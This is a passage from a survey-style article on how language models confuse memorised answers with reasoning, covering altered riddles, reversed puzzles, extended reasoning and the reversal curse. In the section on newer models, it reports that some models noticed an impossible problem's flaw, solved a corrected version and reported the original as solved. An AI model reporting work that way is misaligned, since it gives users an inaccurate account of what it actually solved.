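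*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) examined what such a direction measures and whether it stays the same after further training. It used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 400 questions, half mathematics problems and half factual questions. A single direction sorted 99.75% of the questions correctly, but a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions, without a language model, sorted 96% correctly. The direction may therefore partly reflect vocabulary or subject matter rather than a difference between reasoning and recall.

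Nabi then repeated the analysis on a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. A newly calculated direction still sorted 99.5% of the questions correctly, but it differed from the original. The cosine similarity between the two, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.453 across the layers (an angle of about 63 degrees) and fell as low as 0.17 in the middle layers.

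The change matters for methods that assume the direction stays the same. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) proposes calculating the direction once, at the start of reinforcement learning, and using it to guide training throughout. Nabi did not test whether the change makes this method less effective. The study compared only two versions of one small model and did not steer either one, so it shows that the direction moved but not that the model had begun to reason differently.

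Steering also doesn't always correct a model's errors, even when the relevant information can be read from its state. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports such a failure on medical questions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B with three features that seemed related to reasoning. None of them improved its scores, and one reduced accuracy on a difficult science test from 37.9% to 13.6%. The paper adds that an improvement wouldn't have proved that a feature encodes reasoning, since inserting a few well-chosen words can also raise scores on these tests. The same caution applies to the gains that Hong and colleagues found.

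### How far the findings agree

Experiments with planted errors gave similar results in networks for addition, modular arithmetic and images. In each case, researchers could suppress memorised wrong answers and recover many correct ones. Du and colleagues found that recall depends on the normal calculation, whereas Merullo and colleagues could remove memorised material while leaving logical reasoning almost intact. These findings are compatible if recall depends on the normal calculation but the calculation depends little on recall. For example, the network produces 7143 by changing the outcome of an addition, but it doesn't need that change to add other numbers.

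The two results seem to conflict over arithmetic. Removing memorised answers left addition intact in the network of Du and colleagues, but the curvature edit damaged it in OLMo-2. The difference probably comes from the training data. When every training example is a sum, the weights that perform addition are used constantly and would have high average curvature. In a language model, only a small share of the training text requires addition. Low curvature in a language model is therefore a sign that weights are rarely used, which may be because they store memorised answers or because they apply a rule that few texts require.

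Hong and colleagues count school mathematics as reasoning, and steering a model towards reasoning improved its performance on it, whereas arithmetic behaved more like recall in the curvature study. Both could be right, because problems like the sheep problem require a model to choose the steps and then calculate. Applying the edit and the steering to the same model, and scoring steps and calculations separately, would test this.

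Hong and colleagues describe the direction as switching a model between reasoning and memorisation. The addition network doesn't fit a strict version of this account, because it computed the true sum and recalled the stored label for the same question. Hong and colleagues also define memorisation as failure on altered versions of familiar questions, but they did not calculate memorisation scores, so the steering results don't show which answers the models had memorised in that sense.

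In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) argue that recall and reasoning use partly separate components. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling the components they linked to recall lowered accuracy on recall questions by 15% and hardly affected reasoning. Disabling those linked to reasoning lowered accuracy on reasoning questions by 14% and hardly affected recall. This is weak evidence, because they used only 30 questions of each kind. They also conclude that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning, but the reasoning layers they list are 1, 2 and 18, and their recall layers extend to layer 25.

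### What remains unproven about frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, differ in several ways from the networks in these experiments. Du and colleagues trained their networks on the same sums about 600 times, far more often than a large language model is trained on most of its text. Merullo and Hong and their colleagues edited or steered models with at most 9 billion parameters. Du and colleagues also note that they tested only answers given without written steps. Reasoning models, which learn to write intermediate steps before they answer, have more opportunity to correct a recalled answer or build on it.

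Planted errors are also unusual things for a network to memorise. A wrong sum contradicts a rule that the network can learn from thousands of other examples, so the network can compute the correct answer and then override it. For an arbitrary fact such as a telephone number, removing the stored answer may leave the network with nothing better than a guess.

The addition experiments also don't reproduce the errors that matter most for misapplied knowledge, in which a model carries a stored answer over to a new question. The network of Du and colleagues stored 2,000 wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right, so its exceptions rarely affected other sums. A language model given an altered riddle may instead repeat the stored answer to the original. It may compute the right answer to the altered version and then override it, as the addition network does with 3012 + 2473, or it may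 never compute the right answer. Reading the model's internal state layer by layer while it answers altered questions could help to distinguish these cases.

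## Old answers given to changed problems

The 2,000 wrong answers that the addition network stored rarely affected its other sums. Language models do much worse when someone changes a few words of a famous problem so that the usual answer or method is wrong. Knowing the original can then do harm, because a model may recognise it and answer it instead of the altered problem.

### The cowboy who leaves on Monday

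In tests published in June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues used a wording of the cowboy riddle in which the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy stays for one night. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which removes the trick.

The other 29 pairs follow the same pattern. In one original, three girls share an umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, they have three umbrellas on a rainy day. In another original, the solver must choose the safest of three doors, and the answer is the one with a lion that hasn't eaten in three years, because it must be dead. In the altered version, the lion has gone without food for only three days, and one of the other doors leads to an empty room.

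Each of the nine models answered both versions of every riddle ten times, which gave 5,400 answers. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. It gave credit for any answer that made logical sense, such as that the horse is called Sunday and left on a Monday. The gap between the two versions was larger when only the intended answers were accepted.

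Fascendini and colleagues also tested 100 adults, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper. The adults got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right, whereas the models got 84.9% and 50.7%. About half of the models' answers to altered riddles involved looking for a trick, compared with about an eighth of the adults' answers.

The comparison favoured people, however, because the researchers left out answers from participants who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had learned many of the riddles well. It shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who don't know the originals, but not that people who know them would avoid the mistake.

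### Models that can recite the riddle

The models' high accuracy on the originals could come from skill or from memory. To measure how well each model had memorised the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave it the first 40% of the words of each original and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how much of the original wording it contained in the right order, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as near-verbatim. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. No model could complete certain other riddles.

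The table gives the share of riddles that each model completed near-verbatim and its accuracy on both versions, in per cent.

| Model | Near-verbatim | Originals | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
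| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Models that could recite more of the riddles also solved more of the original versions. That alone proves little, because the strongest models may be better at both tasks. But apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that recited the fewest riddles did best on the altered versions.

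Comparing individual riddles gives more direct evidence. Fascendini and colleagues calculated how a model's accuracy on a riddle varied with how well it could recite that riddle, allowing for differences in the models' overall accuracy and the riddles' difficulty. They expressed the result as an odds ratio, which is the factor by which the odds of a right answer change when recitation improves by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

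Knowing a riddle by heart went with better answers to that riddle and worse answers to its altered version. For each standard deviation of improvement in reciting the original, the odds ratio was 1.43 for solving the original and 0.76 for solving the altered version. If a model had an 85% chance of solving an original and a 50% chance of solving its altered version, reciting the original better by one standard deviation would raise the first chance to about 89% and lower the second to about 43%.

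A general tendency to treat riddle-like questions as tricks would not by itself produce this pattern, since it should affect altered riddles whether or not the model can recite the originals. This tendency is still hard to separate completely from memorisation, because a model that can recite a riddle may also be quicker to recognise it as a riddle. The graders recorded whether a wrong answer was a clever reinterpretation, but not whether it repeated the original solution.

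The effect is also small compared with the 34-point gap between original and altered riddles, although reciting a question is only a rough measure of how firmly a model has stored the answer. Memorising a riddle also does not make the mistake inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, but Gemini got 86% of the altered versions right and Claude only 35%.

One objection is that the models are guessing sensibly, since nearly every riddle-like question in their training data has a trick answer. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, whether one calls this pattern matching or rational inference, the models are not checking whether the question needs a trick. That describes the mistake correctly. A guess based on the form of a question is reasonable when there is nothing else to go on, but the altered riddle includes the fact that the cowboy left on Monday,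 and a rational guesser would use that too. The objection is stronger for altered riddles that nobody would normally ask, such as how a girl is using a book that she is holding open and reading.

### The mistake in worked answers

Longer answers can show where a solution goes wrong. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reverses the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and worthless prizes are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which has the car two times out of three.

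In the reversed version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth a fortune. The host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant has picked a door, the host opens one of the others that hides a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. Whether to switch now depends on how often each first choice leads to this situation. In six typical games:

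- The contestant picks the valuable sheep in two games. The host has to show the ordinary sheep both times.
- The contestant picks the ordinary sheep in two games. The host has to show the valuable one, so neither game matches what happened.
- The contestant picks the car in two games. The host can show either sheep, and shows the ordinary one in one game.

Three games match what happened, and in two of them the contestant already has the valuable sheep, so the right answer is not to switch. Avena and colleagues tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They report that several still gave the classic advice to switch, but don't say how many.

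A model can also turn a changed question back into the familiar one. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of finding the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit next to one another. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three people speak in a set order, and the first and third speakers must both sit next to the second. Any of the ten people can speak second, and that person's two neighbours can speak in either order, so 20 of the 720 possible orders meet the condition and the answer is 1/36.

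Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated that the three speakers must all sit consecutively, but then left out the condition about their order and gave the original problem's answer of 1/12. The model got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of its mistakes to solving the original problem instead.

Sometimes a model explicitly changes the question in its answer. In *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant randomly chooses to walk clockwise or anticlockwise, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants pick the clockwise direction, so they can't collide. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, and one of them wrote that it was reading the sentence as if the ants picked a direction at random.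 The altered puzzle still describes the ants as "randomly" picking the clockwise direction, so a reader could reasonably suspect an error in the wording.

*ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses a maths problem by hiding one of its numbers, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number. For example, if four pens at £3 each cost £12, the reversed problem gives the total of £12 and asks for the price of a pen. In one reversed problem, the right answer was −1 and the answer to the original problem was 20. The model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, but then rejected this result on the grounds that a number of feet can't be negative, wrote 100 − |−1| = 20 and gave 20 as its answer. Since 100 − |−1| is 99, the 20 can't have come from that calculation.

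Zhao and colleagues call this answer anchoring and suggest that memorisation may cause it. It superficially resembles how the addition network computed the correct sum and then overrode it. But a reversed problem states the original answer as one of its facts, so the model could have taken the 20 from the question rather than from memory. Rejecting a negative length was also reasonable.

Answer anchoring is rare as well. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 models with published parameters on reversed problems from six collections, and the models gave the original answer in 0.2% to 2.9% of cases. When a model solved an original problem but failed the reversed version, it repeated the original answer less than 4% of the time. The rate reached 5.7% when the researchers skipped the rewriting step, but this left the original question in the text beside the new one, so some models may have answered the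 wrong question. Rates were generally lower on newer collections, which the models are less likely to have trained on. Zhao and colleagues think this suggests memorisation but does not prove it.

Huang and colleagues also found that, on altered mathematics problems, models more often carried over an assumption, a method or the form of the question than repeated the old answer. For 15 of their 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on these problems matched the original answer. For example, one original problem asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and its altered version asks only for the smallest. On the altered version, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes gave both solutions, 10 and 13, which was the only kind of mistake it made in 20 attempts.

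### How much accuracy earlier models lost

Several larger tests measured how much accuracy models from 2024 and 2025 lost on altered problems. Much stronger models have since replaced them. The test results differ partly because the researchers altered the problems in different ways.

In February 2025, Huang and colleagues published altered versions of 279 difficult problems from school mathematics competitions. Twelve doctoral students made small changes to the wording so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.5% for o1-mini and from 67.0% to 39.4% for GPT-4o. The students also made control versions that the original method could still solve, and o1-mini got 95.0% of these right.

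However, the students were asked to make the altered problems require more advanced skills, so even a model that had never seen the originals would have lost some accuracy. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on altered problems whose easier versions the model could solve. They attributed about 40% of these errors to memorisation for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are rough estimates, because the researchers had to judge from the written solution whether a wrong assumption came from the original problem.

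*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu et al., April 2025) avoided much of this difficulty by using problems for young children. It includes 158 pairs of text problems, all in Chinese. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. The reasoning model o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% and 22.7%.

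Not all of this loss comes from recalling particular problems. About a fifth of the altered problems have no solution. O1 scored only 13.8% on these, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.1%. A model that always gives a solution would fail on them whether or not it had memorised the originals.

In October 2025, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The best models solved almost all of the originals. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. In one puzzle, similar to one that Fascendini and colleagues used, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. One model recommended the lions because they would be dead or too weak to attack. That reasoning fits the original riddle, in which the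 lions haven't eaten in three years.

Models make the same mistake with pictures. Fascendini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tomer Ullman, who showed models pictures that resembled famous optical illusions but contained no illusion. In one, two lines with arrow-like ends really differed in length, but models reported the illusion in which equal lines look unequal.

Yan and colleagues found a similar result with 57 pairs of questions about pictures. One picture consists of identical shaded diamonds, and the whole pattern seems to get darker from top to bottom. The altered question asks whether each diamond gets darker from top to bottom, though each gets darker from bottom to top. Across all the pairs, GPT-4.5 scored 91.2% on the original questions and 17.9% on the altered ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on the originals (63.2%) but higher on the altered questions (38.2%).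 The OpenAI models often named the famous illusion in their answers, while the Claude models usually didn't. Recognising the illusion seems to have helped the models with the original questions and misled them on the altered ones.

### Whether extended reasoning helps

Extended reasoning gives a model a chance to detect a changed condition and revise its first answer. Fascendini and colleagues tested their models without it, so their results don't show how the same models would perform on riddles with it.

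*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) provides the clearest comparison. It tested four models with extended reasoning switched off and on, using 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered competition problems. Of the competition problems, 34 came from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and 50 from the MATH500 collection. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with extended reasoning.

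| Model | Puzzles | AIME problems | MATH500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 → 37.2 | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 → 38.0 | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 → 52.8 | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 → 65.6 | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 |

Extended reasoning made both Qwen models much worse on all three sets and Claude worse on the puzzles. It made no difference to Gemini on the puzzles. The smaller differences on the mathematics problems are within the margin of error.

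Missing the changed condition doesn't fully explain why the models did worse. Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took the condition into account. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B did so in 84% of its answers without extended reasoning and 96% with it, but then often argued the condition away. One puzzle was based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows each month. The altered version makes the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci numbers. Another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but a model treated that statement as a typo.

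Jang and colleagues also measured whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer in meaning to the original problem's solution or to the altered problem's. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, this share tended to grow as the reasoning continued. A brief return to the old solution therefore did little harm, but a model that kept following it rarely recovered.

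Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short at 2,000 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

In the test by Yan and colleagues, extended reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 73.7% to 81.9% on the original problems, but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the altered problems fell from 26.8% to 25.1% with extended reasoning. In the test by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, reasoning models did better than other models from the same companies, but extended reasoning may not be the reason, since the models may have differed in other ways.

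More recent evidence is more favourable to step-by-step reasoning. In June 2026, Avena and colleagues tested eight models on 20 probability problems with counterintuitive answers, and reasoning helped all of them except Mistral Large 3. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84%. But most of these problems test whether a model can avoid an intuitive error, not whether it can abandon a familiar solution, and the researchers don't report separate scores with and without reasoning for the reversed Monty Hall problem. Extended reasoning clearly made some models of early 2025 more likely to give old answers to changed problems, but it is less certain whether it still does so in their successors.

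### Whether a warning helps

Models may fail on altered problems because they take the changed condition for a typing error. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a note that the problems contained no errors and that the model should follow their literal meaning. The note raised o1's accuracy on altered text problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, still less than half its accuracy on the originals. Across all the models, the average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to 47 points. Mistaking changes for typing errors therefore explains some, but not most, of the models' mistakes.

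The warning could also make models worse at the original problems. With it, Gemini 2.0 Pro improved from 20.9% to 31.9% on the altered problems but fell from 81.9% to 44.4% on the originals. Models often became too strict about wording. For instance, when asked whether a game was fair, they would question the definition of fairness and refuse to give a definite answer.

Other warnings had similarly limited effects. Jang and colleagues tried three hints, each aimed at a common way models overrode the stated conditions. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on the hint. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt to tell models to read the problem twice, make no assumptions, avoid memorised solutions and check their answer against the question. This improved the accuracy of five smaller models by 4.7 to 10.1 points, but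 the best of them still got only 56.4% of the altered puzzles right.

Showing a model the original problem and its solution might help it spot the change, but can also reinforce the old method. When Huang and colleagues did this, the large models corrected many of their errors on altered problems but made many new ones, and most models gained less than five points overall. Yan and colleagues had more success when they added their warning to the original problem and solution, which raised o1's accuracy to 49.4%.

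Yan and colleagues helped some models recognise unsolvable problems by adding a warning and an example of another unsolvable problem. GPT-4.5 recognised 13.1% of the problems without these additions and 58.1% with them, while DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3.1% to 11.3%. GPT-4.5's improvement suggests that it could already recognise many unsolvable problems but didn't normally treat "unsolvable" as an acceptable answer.

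### Whether newer models still make the mistake

Newer models are not always better at altered problems. In the riddle test of June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0% of the altered riddles right, compared with 47.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to them. However, GPT-5.4 scored 43.3%, slightly below the older GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest of the nine models. Fascendini and colleagues don't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much better. Its result shows that a model can have learned the originals well and still answer the altered versions correctly, so developers seem able to fix the mistake.

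None of these tests of altered famous problems includes models from late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (Yang and Wang, October 2026), which tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a solvable problem and a version that a single change makes impossible. In one pair, the forces on a beam must lift its left end off the ground, but in the impossible version a gauge shows that this end has moved down. The prompt didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed, though it let them report that they couldn't solve it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only seven.

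This is good evidence that the newest models can check a stated condition against the rest of a problem. It is weak evidence about recall, because a computer program generated the problems, so the models had no famous original whose answer they could have stored. A model could pass this test and still tell the contestant in the reversed Monty Hall problem to switch, since nothing in that problem is impossible.

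The failures are more relevant to altered problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in total. In 11 of these cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported the original as solved. Correcting the altered ant puzzle in this way would restore the random choice of direction and produce the old answer of 3/4, even if the model had read the new wording correctly.

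## Facts tied to the wording in which they were learned

Language models apply stored answers too widely on altered problems. They can also apply them too narrowly, giving a fact in reply to one question but not to another that asks for the same thing. How a model has memorised a fact affects which questions it can later answer.

### Learning a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people and then tested it in both directions. Some of the facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". On these, the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions correctly 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. For facts that put the name first, its accuracy was 50.0% in the trained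 direction and 0% in reverse.

Given a description from the name-first facts, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. Training on 30 wordings of each fact, all in the same order, did not help. Neither did including other facts in both orders to show that such statements can be reversed, using larger models, or adding more data. But models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so they are capable of the inference but don't make it for facts stored in their parameters.

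Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them. For the 1,573 parent-child pairs it got right, they then asked for the child of each parent. GPT-4 named only 33%, even though it needed just one correct answer in ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

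*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some statements have no valid reverse. "A heron is a bird" doesn't mean that a bird is a heron. In the GPT-3 experiment, each description fitted only one person, so the reverse always held.

### Why next-word training leaves out the reverse

When a language model in training reaches the name in the sentence about "Abyssal Melodies", its loss depends on

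P(Uriah Hawthorne | The composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is)

Training on a sentence that gives the title before the name raises the probability of the name given the title by changing how the model processes the title. The reverse question depends on the probability of the title given the name, which the model never has to predict when it trains on that sentence. Berglund and colleagues suggest this as a likely explanation but did not test it.

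Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of it for a very simple transformer with one layer. Their model scores each possible answer using a grid of weights W:

score(answer | person, relation) = ½ (W[answer, person] + W[answer, relation])

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises W[Bob, Alice], but the answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on a different entry, W[Alice, Bob]. After training on many couples in this direction only, the model gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife. The proof assumes that the model gives equal attention to the person and the relation, and that it represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". This matches GPT-3, in which the right name was no more probable than a random one.

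### Teaching the reverse

If this explanation is right, a model should learn the reverse when training makes it predict the first name as well as the second. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with masked training, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They also adapted this to a next-word model by placing a copy of each sentence, with blanks in it, before the full sentence. On invented celebrities, reverse accuracy was near zero with ordinary next-word training, 45.0% with the adapted version and 86.4% with a masked model. When the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, both the adapted and masked models scored 0%.

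Even then, the models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states for 20 facts and their reverses, and found the two far apart. Tests with simple classifiers also showed no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. These tests could have missed a more complex connection.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, propose training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. They argue that more text alone won't solve the problem because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so even in trillions of tokens, many facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

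To avoid training on reversed facts, Ma and colleagues added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". In a model with 1 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on reverse questions from about zero to 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. Some errors occurred because the added sentences encourage the model to repeat the name in the question, so it answers that Bob's wife is Bob.

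### Reverse questions in recent models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without this text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to reliably answer questions in both directions for a quarter to a third of them.

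The reversal curse is much weaker in these GPT-5 results than in the GPT-3 experiment. GPT-5 could answer questions in the original direction for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and in reverse for 74%. Well-known facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training data, which would hide much of the problem. Extended reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Another possible explanation is that the models learned it in only one direction. A model that has learned only that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club may be unable to name the band when asked which one played its first gig there. But if "Oasis" is among the options, the model can start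 from that name and use the fact in the direction it learned. Extended reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model generate possible bands and check each one.

Rare facts were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. Without extended reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. Performance on rare facts also declined most when Merullo and colleagues edited a model's weights.

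Models designed for extended reasoning used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. On altered problems, extended reasoning sometimes led models back to an old answer that was wrong, but for these facts the old answer is correct.

### Storing a fact without being able to extract it

Large language models train on so much text that researchers rarely know how a fact first appeared in a model's training data. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models on their biographies. A typical biography gives Anya Briar Forger's date of birth (October 2, 1996), birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers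 about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

With one biography per person, a model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered few questions about the second half of the people. More training didn't help, even when a larger model went through the biographies 1,350 times. Varying the biographies greatly improved the answers.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
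|---|---|
| One, with sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings in the same order | 41 |
| One wording in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

Probes showed why a model trained on one biography per person usually couldn't answer questions about those people. A probe that read the model's internal state just after the person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, while one that read it just before the employer appeared in the text was right almost every time. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the birth date and university. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name from that passage, so the model doesn't produce the answer. The model did best on birth dates, with 33% correct, because they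 always came straight after the name.

When the wording and order vary, the name is the only part of the text that reliably comes before the employer, so the model learns to link the two directly. After the model had trained on five varied biographies of each person, probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared.

Varied biographies of some people can help a model answer questions about others who have only one. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these added people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each still had a single biography. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. Including questions and answers in the initial training also raised accuracy, to 86.6% with one biography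 per person.

Training on varied wordings helps a model handle the kinds of change those wordings include. In the GPT-3 experiment, 30 wordings of each fact helped with new questions in the same direction but not with reversed ones, because every wording kept the name and description in the same order. Masked training helped with reversal, but it isn't a general remedy either. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a masked model usually couldn't answer questions about facts made up of several related words, even after training on varied biographies. The model could guess a masked "Bellevue" from the "WA" beside it, so training did little to make it link the city to the person.

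### Other names for the same person

A model can also fail to recall a fact when a question uses a different name for its subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built a test called RedirectQA from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers who search for an alternative name to the right article. For each of 14,672 facts, the test includes questions using the article's title and at least one other name. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

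All 13 models in the study sometimes switched between right and wrong answers when only the name changed. Small differences in spelling, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", had little effect. Misspellings and wrong names had a larger effect, and pseudonyms, former names and abbreviations had the largest. Initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent.

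In a pilot study with a different set of questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7% of 14,489 question pairs. The counts imply that, of the questions it answered correctly with the usual name, it got about 40% wrong with the alternative. Less often, it was right only with the alternative name. In an example from RedirectQA, the model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same man.

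Some of these errors may occur because the model doesn't recognise the name. A person who doesn't know that Jack Back is David Guetta can't give Jack Back's occupation, even if they know Guetta's. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names referred to the same thing, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, little better than chance. Such a model may have stored the occupation properly but lack the separate fact that both names refer to the same person.

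Facts learned under one name for a person or thing carry over to its other names to some extent. In models with public training data, accuracy under a given name rose with how often that name appeared in the data. It also rose with how often the person or thing appeared under any name, even after the researchers controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. The correlations were weak and don't prove a causal link, but they suggest that a model doesn't store an entirely separate set of facts for each name.

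### Rewording the whole question

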